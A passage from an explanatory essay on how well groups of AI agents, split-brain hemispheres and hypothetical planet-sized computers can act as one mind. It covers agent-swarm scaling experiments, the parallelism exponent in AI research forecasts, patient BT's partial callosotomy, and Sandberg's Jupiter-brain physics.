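| Speeding up a language model | 0.724 | 1.334 | −8% |

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. The biggest gain was on Carleson's theorem, a result in mathematical analysis. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 on it, and an average team of ten scored higher.

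Wang and colleagues explain the results with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve of statistics, then the best of N attempts scores on average

mean + standard deviation × a(N)

Here a(N) is how many standard deviations the best of N attempts typically lies above the mean. It is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in separate copies adds less than the one before.

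On the node-classification task, single agents have a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten have a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. Ten teams have fewer chances at an unusually high score than 100 single agents, but their higher mean more than compensates. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from choosing the best of several results.

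A team's average score doesn't always keep rising as it adds agents. Wang and colleagues tried large teams on four tasks, and on all four the score fell between 64 agents and 100. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than 100 agents that never communicated. One likely reason is that agents copy each other. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying can leave a large team pursuing only one idea, though it helps a small team spread a good idea quickly.

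Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times, so the decline may be partly due to chance. The forum may also have contributed, because in teams of 64 or more its index listed only the newest and unread posts. A better shared record might have let the large teams keep improving, as Prove2Me did for the Fermat agents.

Teams did worse when one agent managed the work and the others couldn't talk to each other. On the three tasks that Wang and colleagues report, these teams fell behind even separate agents. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of a discovery only through it. In the second Fermat run, the lead also assigned work to 999 helpers, but they could read one another's notes and create tasks themselves. So the harm seems to come more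 from routing all work and information through one agent than from having a leader.

Running more copies of a small model can partly make up for not using a stronger one. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. On Carleson's theorem, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one Qwen team. But eight Qwen teams could be run for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and the best team scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the best agent. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on eight tasks, and the Qwen teams won on four. GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied little from run to run, so running it again added little.

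All of this depends on a program that can pick out the best attempt. A hundred copies that each recommend a different business strategy are much less useful, because someone has to judge which is right.

### Whether teams only save time

People disagree about whether a team of agents only gets to a result sooner or can reach results that one agent never would. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, described in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, suggest that beyond a certain team size, adding agents mostly saves time. The largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

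The best evidence that teams can do more than this is a paper that researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released in September 2026. On certain benchmarks, their teams scored higher than single agents with plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. The paper is probably the one by Park and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite, in which up to five identical agents shared verified progress through a common log. Whether the result holds beyond a few examples is an open question, according to Understanding AI.

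Wang and colleagues' node-classification task gives some support to the Microsoft and Berkeley result. Doubling a single agent's time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, which is the same number of agent-hours, raised the average by 5.4 points. This is some evidence against the argument that a faster mind can match a larger group at anything, because an agent running at double speed would have done no more in 6 hours than the single agent did in 12.

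However, one computer running at double speed could also run both agents in turn, a few steps at a time, and get the same result in the same 6 hours. The single agent had enough processing capacity but lacked a second context, in which another line of work could develop without being committed to the first approach.

A team can reach results that a single stream of reasoning doesn't, even with far more time. A sufficiently fast computer could reach the same results by running all the team's members in turn. An AI on one fast machine could therefore get the better results of a team by dividing its work among several contexts. Running those contexts in parallel on extra hardware would only save time.

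### The parallelism exponent

Economists have a standard way to express how much time extra workers save. If N workers tackle a problem together,

combined output = output of one worker × N^λ

The parallelism exponent, λ, is 1 if the work divides perfectly and 0 if extra workers add nothing. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because workers who share a problem duplicate effort and get in one another's way. Researchers can estimate λ by comparing how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. If ten agents take a quarter of the time one agent does, they work four times as fast, and λ is log 4 / log 10, or 0.60.

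Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. Ord notes that economists find similar values for human teams. The table shows what this range would mean for groups of different sizes.

| Copies | Equivalent number of single agents | Agent-hours used, compared with one agent doing the same work |
|---|---|---|
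| 10 | 3.2 to 5.0 | 2.0 to 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 | 4.0 to 10 times |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 | 7.9 to 32 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 631 | 16 to 100 times |

An AI that copies itself onto ten times the hardware would therefore finish a shared project three to five times as fast. If the same exponent applied to the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, their 88-hour run would equal roughly one to six years of work by one agent. This estimate is rough because OpenAI used a different model.

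AI teams score no better than human ones, which is a little surprising. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, points out that copies should be easier to coordinate. They can start with the same weights and context, and they can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Either today's teams use these advantages poorly, or duplicated work cancels them out.

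The exponent also depends on the task. Copies that serve different customers have a λ near 1 because they don't share a problem. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that teams bring large gains only when a task splits into parts that need little shared context. It also argues that most economically valuable tasks can be split this way. If that is right, the exponent could be low on research problems but high across most of the economy.

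Even for one task, λ can change as the team grows. Under Amdahl's law, the job with a 5% serial share gets a speed-up of 6.9 from ten processors, which corresponds to a λ of 0.84. With a hundred processors λ falls to 0.61, and with a thousand to 0.43, because the serial part takes up a larger share of the total time as the rest gets faster. An exponent measured with ten or a hundred agents could therefore be far too high for a million.

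### What this means for AI research

The size of λ matters most if AI systems do the research that improves AI. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the model that many forecasters use, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, δ is each researcher's productivity, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If AIs do the research and A is the efficiency of their software, L equals the available compute times A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. With fixed compute, the rate of progress is then proportional to A^(1 + λ − β).

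Growth is faster than exponential in this model if λ is larger than β. If β were 0.6, a λ of 0.7 would meet this condition, while a λ of 0.5 would make growth slower than exponential. Ord's range for current swarms includes both outcomes. Ord also argues that each round of improvement takes time, and that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless that time shrinks towards zero. Adding more researchers to each round doesn't by itself make that happen.

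Many forecasts assume a much higher exponent. Naam notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that in an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling effective research labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.6, which implies a λ of about 1.4. With a thousand times as much labour, research would go 1,000 times as fast under the first assumption and nearly 14,000 times as fast under the second. Under Ord's estimate for swarms, it would go 32 to 126 times as fast. An exponent above 1 would mean that each new researcher makes the others more productive, and the tests with large teams show little sign of that.

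Naam is more pessimistic than Ord. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but thinks they do little to solve harder ones. He reads the experiments as showing logarithmic returns or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents adds at most as much as the one before. The a(N) values for separate attempts fit this, since they rise by less with each tenfold increase.

Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. If every tenfold increase in agents added 100 rating points, Naam would call the returns logarithmic. But 100 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so the odds follow a power law in the number of agents, with an exponent of 0.25. A flattening curve of test scores doesn't prove that extra copies are nearly worthless, because their value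 depends on what a few more points are worth. In research, a discovery may depend entirely on those last few points.

Trammell objects to both kinds of curve because neither has a ceiling. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. Trammell argues that "parallelization technology" limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. The term covers the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Prove2Me is an example, since the Fermat agents achieved little before they had it.

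Progress after AI takes over AI research would then depend on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve even more slowly, research may stay faster than before but stop accelerating.

Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times as fast any time soon, but hasn't ruled out making it three times as fast. With Ord's exponents, a threefold speed-up would take 5 to 9 times as many agents, and a hundredfold one would take 720 to 10,000 times as many. Trammell proposes testing how reliable such figures are by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each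 group gets in a fixed time. Researchers would then improve the agents' tools and repeat the test to see whether the point at which extra agents stop helping has moved.

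## Two hemispheres: how much connection one mind needs

Teams of AI agents often fail because information held by one agent never reaches the others. The human brain could easily have the same problem, since its two halves receive different information. The left hemisphere receives input from the right side of the visual field and the right hand, moves that hand and, in most people, controls speech. The right hemisphere handles the left side of the visual field and the left hand. Yet most people can name a spoon held in either hand without looking, so the two halves normally work as one system.

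The main link between the two hemispheres is the corpus callosum, a broad band of nerve fibres. *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* cites a 1954 estimate of 170 to 190 million fibres, while *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 200 to 800 million. If the number is 200 million, only about one in eighty of the cortex's 16 billion neurons sends a fibre across.

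### What happens when surgeons cut the link

In a callosotomy, now a rare last resort, a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga discovered that the operation leaves the hemispheres unable to share much of what they perceive. Sperry was a joint winner of the 1981 Nobel Prize for his work with callosotomy patients, as Zaidel and Fabri (2024) recall in *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*.

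*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a patient who sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says only "dog", because the hemisphere that controls speech saw only that word. The left hand, which the other hemisphere controls, draws a fire. Each hemisphere understands its own word, but the patient never mentions a hot dog.

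Tests for this disconnection syndrome compare uncrossed trials, in which the same hemisphere receives the information and gives the answer, with crossed trials, in which one hemisphere receives the information and the other has to answer. Patients have the syndrome if they do well on uncrossed trials but no better than chance on crossed ones. The uncrossed trials rule out simpler explanations, such as a numb hand. One patient, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing when an examiner put an object in her left hand. But when the examiner touched that hand, she could point to the spot with her left thumb.

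### A delay of a twentieth of a second

The cut doesn't stop all communication. In a standard timing test, a light flashes on one side of the visual field and the person presses a button as fast as possible. If the flash is on the left, the right hemisphere can do the whole task when the person uses the left hand, but a signal has to cross when they use the right. The difference between the two response times measures the crossing delay, although some researchers interpret it as the time one hemisphere needs to activate the other.

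*Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* (Westerhausen, 2022) combined the results of such tests from the previous 50 years. The delay averaged 2.9 milliseconds in healthy people and 49 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 36 to 61) in 15 patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. In patients who had kept the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum, the delay averaged only 8.8 milliseconds.

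Patients were also more than 100 milliseconds slower than healthy people on uncrossed trials, even after a partial section. Epilepsy or the surgery may have slowed them in general. Comparing crossed with uncrossed trials in the same patient removes most of this effect.

Cutting the connection between the hemispheres limits what they can send each other far more than it slows the signals down. After a complete cut, simple signals such as "something flashed" seem to take slower routes through deeper parts of the brain, but an object's identity usually doesn't get across. A patient holding a comb in the left hand could wait a full minute and still be unable to name it, so an extra delay of a twentieth of a second can't explain the failure.

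### Patient BT

BT had the operation at 22. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that his surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but had to stop because an artery was becoming congested. About a centimetre of the splenium remained. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that about 90% was removed. That figure is a share of the structure, not a count of fibres, but if the fibres are evenly spread, BT kept around 20 million of 200 million.

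The splenium mainly connects visual areas, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others. They first examined him almost six years after surgery and gave him the full set of tests more than a year later. They compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely.

In one test, the patient looks at the examiner's nose and says how many fingers the examiner is holding up to one side. In another, the examiner touches a finger on one of a blindfolded patient's hands, and the patient indicates the matching place on the other. Patients also name objects by touch. The table shows the number of correct answers on crossed trials.

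| Crossed test | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not available |
| Matching a touch on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT also copied patterns with coloured blocks and made gestures on spoken command without mistakes, using either hand. The right hemisphere is usually better at the block task, and the gestures depend on the left hemisphere's understanding of language. He performed on every test as if his corpus callosum were intact.

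The touch test is much more convincing than the naming and block-pattern tests. In the naming test, BT did better than NR by only one object. NR also copied every block pattern with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation. In the touch test, someone guessing among five fingers would get ten right in a row about once in ten million attempts, and all three patients with a complete section did no better than chance.

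But the tests require very little information to cross between the hemispheres. A choice among five fingers takes only 2.3 bits, and BT had as long as he needed to send them. Passing proves that his hemispheres could exchange several kinds of simple facts, which the other patients' hemispheres mostly couldn't, but the remaining fibres may not have carried everything that a full corpus callosum would.

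In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues used brain scans to measure how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. In patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, this coupling broke down across much of the brain. In BT, it looked nearly normal, even in networks involved in attention and abstract thought.

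Two disconnected systems may show coupled activity if they receive the same input. In a 2024 Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, researchers reported that the visual areas of patients with a complete section seemed coupled when their eyes were open but not when they were closed. But shared input is a poor explanation for BT's results, because the other patients had similar input and their coupling still broke down.

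### How a small remnant might be enough

Bekir and colleagues think BT's brain probably reorganised in the years after surgery. Signals from the front of one hemisphere might now travel to the back, cross through the splenium and go forward again on the other side. The messages may also have become more abstract. If the right hemisphere recognises a spoon by touch, sending the idea of a spoon would take far fewer fibres than sending the pressure on each fingertip.

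They also suggest that the brain may be able to reorganise around the remaining fibres only if there are more than some threshold number. This could explain why earlier patients with similar surgery did worse. One of them, JKN, had some disconnection and may have kept a smaller part of the splenium than BT.

The timing of the tests is another possible explanation. A patient known as Case 9 had problems with some tasks in tests two to six months after surgery, and JKN's tests probably took place within the first year. A third patient, DB, officially failed the naming test but named 75% of the objects in her left hand correctly, which is closer to BT's result than to a complete failure. In 1971, Sperry and two colleagues had already described two patients with partial sections and no disconnection syndrome, but they had no MRI scans to confirm how much of the connection had survived.

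*On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Roland, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence against slow reorganisation. The team scanned 22 patients before surgery and again a day after. In the six who kept the splenium, the visual areas remained coupled, but the areas for touch and movement did not. Three patients had another scan two to seven years later, and none had regained the lost coupling. But only one of those three had kept the splenium, and that patient was a sedated four-year-old, so the follow-up is weak evidence about an adult like BT.

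The same scans suggest that some rerouting is immediate. Coupling between the frontal lobes fell less after a partial section than after a complete one, although both operations cut the fibres that join them directly. Roland and colleagues conclude that areas at the back of the brain can relay signals between the frontal lobes. BT's brain may have had a weak indirect route at first and strengthened it over the following years.

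BT's results alone show that an adult can pass touch and language tests without the parts of the corpus callosum that supposedly handle those functions. They don't show how many fibres most people would need, or whether BT had problems soon after surgery that later disappeared. He might have had language in both hemispheres before the operation, but that wouldn't explain his perfect score on the touch test. Michael Miller, who led the work, has begun to scan patients repeatedly after surgery, which should show whether and when the brain reorganises.

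### One conscious mind or two

Researchers disagree about whether a patient with a complete section has one conscious mind or two, which is a separate question from what the hemispheres can share. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on both sides, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to settle the dispute.

Sperry and Gazzaniga's early experiments led to the view that each hemisphere has its own mind. A patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but he couldn't explain why. In another experiment, a digit appeared on Joe's left. He guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he said the right number. This looks like a game between two players, but it could also be one person who knows the answer and has trouble putting it into words.

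Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave like one person and say they feel unchanged. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported results that also favoured a single mind. Their patient was better at matching pictures on the left and better at naming them on the right, but answering aloud, with the left hand or with the right hand made no difference. If each hemisphere had its own mind and controlled its own hand, the left hand should have done best with pictures on the left. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious agent.

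Critics replied that the hemispheres could coordinate their answers without sharing a mind. Deeper parts of the brain might pass some of the information between them. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz proposed that one hemisphere cues the other through tiny eye or face movements, which would work well when there are only a few possible answers.

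The dispute continued in March 2026, when both sides spoke at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Edward de Haan reported that two patients could recognise objects anywhere in the visual field and respond with either hand or aloud, including when they were highly confident of their answers. Miller had given his new German patients a version of Pinto's task while tracking their eyes, and found no sign of unified control. Practice may be one reason for the difference. The Italian patients whom Marcantoni and colleagues scanned had lived with the cut for 18 to 24 years, while Bekir and colleagues' patients with a complete section had lived with it for less than three years.

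Theories of consciousness don't resolve the dispute, because they differ on whether a conscious mind needs integration. Under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, a complete cut should produce two minds. Christof Koch argued at the same meeting that the split would happen suddenly, when the surgeon cut the last few fibres that kept the whole more integrated than either half. BT's results fit this prediction and an ordinary threshold for exchanging information equally well. Recurrent processing theory, by contrast, allows one mind to experience information that its parts never combine.

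De Haan and colleagues suggest asking both hemispheres to choose freely among four options and reading their choices from brain scans. Two independent agents should agree only about a quarter of the time. This test would work badly on copies of an AI, since copies with the same weights and prompt might often make the same choice without communicating.

### Why larger brains keep more work local

A brain can't solve the problem of integration by connecting everything to everything. In 2000, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammals, from shrews to elephants, and found that the volume of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, grows faster than that of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies:

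white matter ∝ grey matter^1.23

A cortex with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter, and one with a thousand times as much has nearly 5,000 times as much. Zhang and Sejnowski explained this by assuming that each square millimetre of cortex sends out long-distance wiring with the same total cross-section in every species. Those wires are longer in a larger brain. If length were the only change, the exponent would be 4/3, because the distance across a brain grows with the cube root of its volume. But larger brains also have a slightly thicker cortex, and so less surface for their volume, which reduces the exponent to 1.23.

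Even with this much wiring, a larger brain is less fully connected. To keep each neuron connected to the same fraction of the others, a brain with ten times as many neurons would need a hundred times as many connections, and most of those would be longer too.

Distance also delays signals. In 1994, James Ringo and colleagues estimated that a signal in a typical fibre takes about 25 milliseconds or more to cross the human corpus callosum. With steps of one millisecond, the delay ratio between the hemispheres would be about 25. The 2.9-millisecond delay in healthy people in the flash test probably depends on a few unusually fast fibres. Doubling a fibre's thickness roughly doubles its signal speed but quadruples its cross-section, so the brain doesn't have room to make every fibre fast.

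Four crossings between the hemispheres take a tenth of a second at 25 milliseconds each. Ringo and colleagues conjectured that one hemisphere therefore comes to handle fast tasks with many back-and-forth steps, such as producing speech, and that this is why the hemispheres specialise. Delay can't be the whole explanation, because many fish and birds with small brains also have specialised hemispheres. But the conjecture fits the pattern that larger brains do more of their work locally and send the results over long distances.

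### Joining two brains

If cutting a link can divide one mind, connecting two people's brains might unite their minds. Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose this in *Coalescing Minds* and call it a reverse split-brain operation. In their example, an idea in economics may resemble one in physics, but an economist and a physicist each know too little about the other's field to notice or to know what to ask. If their brains were joined, each person's knowledge would be available to the other without either having to choose what to explain.

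Sotala and Valpola name several conditions for two connected brains to become one mind. There must be enough connections, probably "at least millions". The electrode array they cited in 2012 had 96. The two brains must also follow similar rules for deciding what to attend to. Brain areas constantly compete to interpret what they receive, and signals from other areas help one interpretation win. If you see a dim shape and hear a bark, the sound helps "dog" beat "bush". Two brains would become one mind only if each could influence the other strongly enough for both to settle on the same interpretation.

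The signals would mean nothing to either brain at first. Each would have to learn from experience what the other's activity predicted, and Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days and more likely months or years.

Even if a merger succeeded, Sotala and Valpola think two directly joined brains would probably have a single focus of attention, so the new mind would know more but could think about only one thing at a time. After complete split-brain surgery, by contrast, the two hemispheres seem able to search different halves of a scene independently. Sotala and Valpola propose keeping several streams of thought by connecting people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain in which separate processes could share the same memory. AI streams that share an attention cache already work similarly.

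BT's case makes their estimate of the number of connections more plausible, since his hemispheres seem to manage with perhaps 20 million fibres. If each fibre carries ten bits a second, which is a rough guess, the whole link carries 200 megabits a second, about as much as a good home internet connection. The delay is also easy to match, since a typical signal takes 25 milliseconds to cross the corpus callosum, and light can travel 5,000 kilometres through optical fibre in that time.

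But BT's hemispheres had spent 22 years learning to work together before the operation, and they still shared a body and the deeper parts of a brain. His case is evidence of how little connection can keep one mind together. Joining the minds of two strangers may take much more. Copies of an AI have an advantage over strangers because the same internal signals mean the same thing in each copy.

A thin link was enough for BT because each hemisphere can do most of its work alone. TJ's right hemisphere could still feel a touch and point to it after TJ lost the whole corpus callosum. A chip that holds one-eightieth of a neural network can't do anything comparable. An AI meant to think as one mind over a slow link would therefore do better with parts that can each see, reason and act. Those parts would also have to use one another's discoveries, which AI streams with a shared cache sometimes failed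 to do.

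## A mind the size of a planet

BT's hemispheres were only centimetres apart. If an AI turned a planet's worth of matter into computers, its parts would be thousands of kilometres apart, however many links it built between them. People call such a machine a Jupiter brain, although it needn't be as large as Jupiter and might house a society of minds rather than a single one. Sandberg works out what physics would allow in a 1999 study and a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*

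### How far apart the parts can be

The delay ratio is the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. If it has to stay near 1, the length of a step limits how large the system can be. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light covers 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Sandberg concludes that a software mind running at human speed could extend about that far before delays began to slow it down. The Earth is 12,700 kilometres across, so it would fit within this limit even if every exchange required a round trip, which would halve the limit to 15,000 kilometres.

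For a sphere whose parts all keep in step, the later essay gives

radius < step time × speed of light / 2

A planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres needs steps of at least 0.04 seconds, so it could run at most 25 steps a second. With steps of a nanosecond, roughly those of an ordinary processor, the radius can be at most 15 centimetres, or 7.5 centimetres if each step must include a reply. With steps of a femtosecond, about the fastest that molecules can switch without breaking apart, the sphere would be smaller than most bacteria.

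For a mind that thinks at human speed, gravity limits the size of a solid sphere before signal delay does. Sandberg calculates that a diamond sphere with a radius of more than 9,760 kilometres would collapse, because the pressure inside would break the bonds between its atoms. Halving the density doubles the possible radius and allows four times the mass, but signals then take twice as long to cross.

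### Heat has to leave through the surface

A sphere with no cooling system loses heat only from its surface. Doubling the radius gives it eight times as much hot machinery but only four times as much surface, so the surface has to get hotter. The largest possible radius is

radius = 3σT⁴ / P

where T is the highest temperature the machine can stand, in kelvins, P is the heat produced per cubic metre, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The formula assumes that heat moves easily through the interior.

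In the later essay, circuits that give off 100 watts per cubic centimetre could fill a sphere at most 29 centimetres in radius. That estimate is generous because it assumes a surface at 3,600 kelvins, about the point at which molecular matter melts. In 1999 Sandberg assumed a limit of around 1,000 kelvins, at which the same circuits could fill a sphere only 1.7 millimetres in radius. Matter producing as little heat as the human brain, about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, could form a sphere 2 kilometres in radius at 3,600 kelvins. A planet-sized machine would have to produce less than 5 watts per cubic metre.

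Some circuit designs waste less energy on each operation when they run more slowly, so their heat output falls with the square of their speed. At about 3% of full speed, they give off a thousandth of the heat. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this to circuits made of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons. These circuits could fill a sphere 470 metres in radius at full speed, or 470 kilometres in radius at 3% of full speed.

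The larger sphere has a billion times the volume, so even at 3% of the speed it does about 32 million times as much computation per second. However, its steps are only 32 times as long, so the largest region that can stay synchronized is only 32 times as wide, while the whole machine is a thousand times as wide. It therefore contains about 32,000 times as many separate regions as the small sphere. Running a large machine slow and cool gets the most computation out of it but leaves it less unified.

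Pumping coolant through the machine lets it shed more heat, but the pipes take up room. By the essay's estimate, in a sphere of quantum-dot circuits one kilometre in radius and running at full speed, the circuits could fill less than 1% of the volume. At 3% of full speed, they could fill 86%. The pipes also push the circuits further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them.

### A planet made of wiring

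Sandberg's paper includes a design for a Jupiter brain called Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. The paper's figures imply that more than 99.9% of Zeus would be wiring.

Zeus consists of small processors, called nodes, that switch once a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). To keep the delay ratio at 1 inside a node, Sandberg makes each node 0.3 millimetres across, with a volume of 0.027 cubic millimetres. Each node has 100 links, 99 to its neighbours and one long-range. Two nodes share each link, so there are half as many long-range links as nodes.

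A long link averages about 12,000 kilometres in length, so although its cross-section is only 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, it fills 120 cubic millimetres. Half a link is 60 cubic millimetres, about 2,200 times the volume of the node it serves. Wiring therefore makes up 99.95% of Zeus's volume, and all the nodes together would form a layer 1,350 metres thick around a ball of cables.

Wiring's share of the volume depends on the assumptions. If only one link in a thousand were long-range, wiring would still take up 99.5%. The links in the design are also about a tenth of a micrometre wide, narrower than a wavelength of visible light, so practical ones might need more room. The problem is hard to escape because links get longer as the machine grows. With the same nodes and links, wiring would already fill half of a sphere 4 kilometres in radius.

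Zeus can also use very little power for its size. Erasing a bit of information always releases heat, though less at low temperatures, so Sandberg keeps the machine at 4 kelvins and has it compute almost entirely with reversible operations, which erase nothing. It still has to erase bits to correct errors. At 4 kelvins, the whole surface can radiate only about 10 billion watts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, which allows 3 milliwatts for each cubic kilometre.

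Spreading the machine out solves the heat problem but makes the delay much worse. Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm of separate structures around a star, as far out as the Earth is from the Sun. It could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus, but a message between distant parts would take 11 minutes on average. His third design, Chronos, packs its mass into a 100-kilometre sphere of quark matter, which is far denser than any ordinary material. Its steps would be so short that its delay ratio would be 3 × 10²⁰, billions of times higher than that of Zeus. Making a machine smaller therefore makes it more unified only if its step time doesn't shrink faster than its size.

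### The case for staying small

These numbers support a simple argument against very large minds. The limit of 30,000 kilometres applies to a mind that thinks at human speed, but electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons, and an AI would presumably use that speed. A mind a thousand times as fast as a person's could extend only 30 kilometres, and one a million times as fast could extend only 30 metres. In Zeus, a node completes about 40 billion steps while an average long-distance message is on its way. If each step took a second, the message would take over 1,200 years. On this view, a planet-sized mind would spend nearly all its time waiting, and a much smaller computer would think better.

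The argument is sound for a single line of thought in which every step may need information from anywhere in the machine. Spreading that kind of thinking across a planet is a poor idea for the same reason as splitting one network's layers across two distant sites. But an AI that owns a planet can run its fastest thinking in a compact core and use the rest for storage, or for work that needs few messages. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* predicts that planet-sized machines will be mostly passive storage unless they use reversible computing, since processors tend to be "hot and small".

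### Fast parts and a slow whole

Sandberg replies that a large mind doesn't need to keep all its parts synchronized. It could be organized like the brain, where slower systems supervise fast modules, but with more levels. The highest level would be slow but might not notice, just as people experience quick actions as their own decisions even when they become conscious of them only afterwards.

The table shows one way to divide Zeus so that the delay ratio is 1 at every level. The level names are only labels.

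| Level | Time per step | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|
| Node | 1 picosecond | 0.3 millimetres |
| Block | 1 nanosecond | 30 centimetres |
| District | 1 microsecond | 300 metres |
| Region | 1 millisecond | 300 kilometres |
| Whole machine | 60 milliseconds | 18,000 kilometres |

Five levels are enough to cover a planet, and the top level still takes more than 16 steps a second, which is fast enough to deal with people. The later essay adds that the outside world could seem to move at a comfortable pace to a whole civilisation built this way, while seeming frozen to its fastest members.

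But some decisions can't be made locally. Suppose the cooling system of Zeus begins to fail and can support only half of the machine. The half whose work matters less should shut down, but each half has information only about how much its own work matters.

This is easy given enough time. Each half sends the other a number, and the half with the lower number stops. The messages take up to 60 milliseconds to arrive. Sending both numbers to a controller at the centre takes just as long, 30 milliseconds in and 30 back out. If the cooling system will last another second, the hierarchy works and Zeus acts as one agent.

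If it will last only 10 milliseconds, no arrangement of levels can help. The top level could save the machine by setting a rule in advance, such as "the western half stops", but if either half is equally likely to be doing the more important work, the rule makes the wrong choice half the time. A rule can do better only by taking account of how important each half's work is, and that risks disaster. If the eastern half's choice depended on the importance of its own work, the western half couldn't predict that choice in time, and sometimes both halves would stop or neither would.

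So Sandberg's reply fails only for urgent decisions that need facts from both sides. Most sudden events start in one place, and a machine that expects trouble can keep enough spare cooling to make the decision less urgent. A designer can't remove every case, but the failures may be rare enough that the machine behaves as one agent nearly all the time.

A harder question is whether the parts would stay in agreement between messages. Suppose each region of Zeus thinks a million times as fast as a person. While a message crosses the planet, a region can do about 17 hours' worth of human thinking. This seems manageable, since colleagues who write to each other once a day can run a company together. In Uranos, a region that fast would do about 21 years' worth before an average message arrived. By then the facts in the message might be useless, and the region that sent it might have changed its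 mind. Hierarchy makes a planet-sized agent plausible, but an agent made of a swarm around a star much less so.

### How large could a conscious moment be?

A system can act as one agent without having a single conscious experience. The limits on experience could be stricter than the limits on agency, and *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) derives a limit on experience. Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, starts from the idea that a conscious moment combines ingredients such as sights, feelings and thoughts within a short window of time, and then makes two assumptions.

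The first is co-instantiation, which requires all the physical states that make up the moment to be present together at some instant within the window. Bennett compares this to a chord, whose notes sound at the same time. The rival view, which he calls Arpeggio, requires only that each state be present at some point in the window.

The second postulate is that the parts of the system that hold these states must influence one another in both directions before the window closes. If so, then

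diameter ≤ κ × signal speed × window

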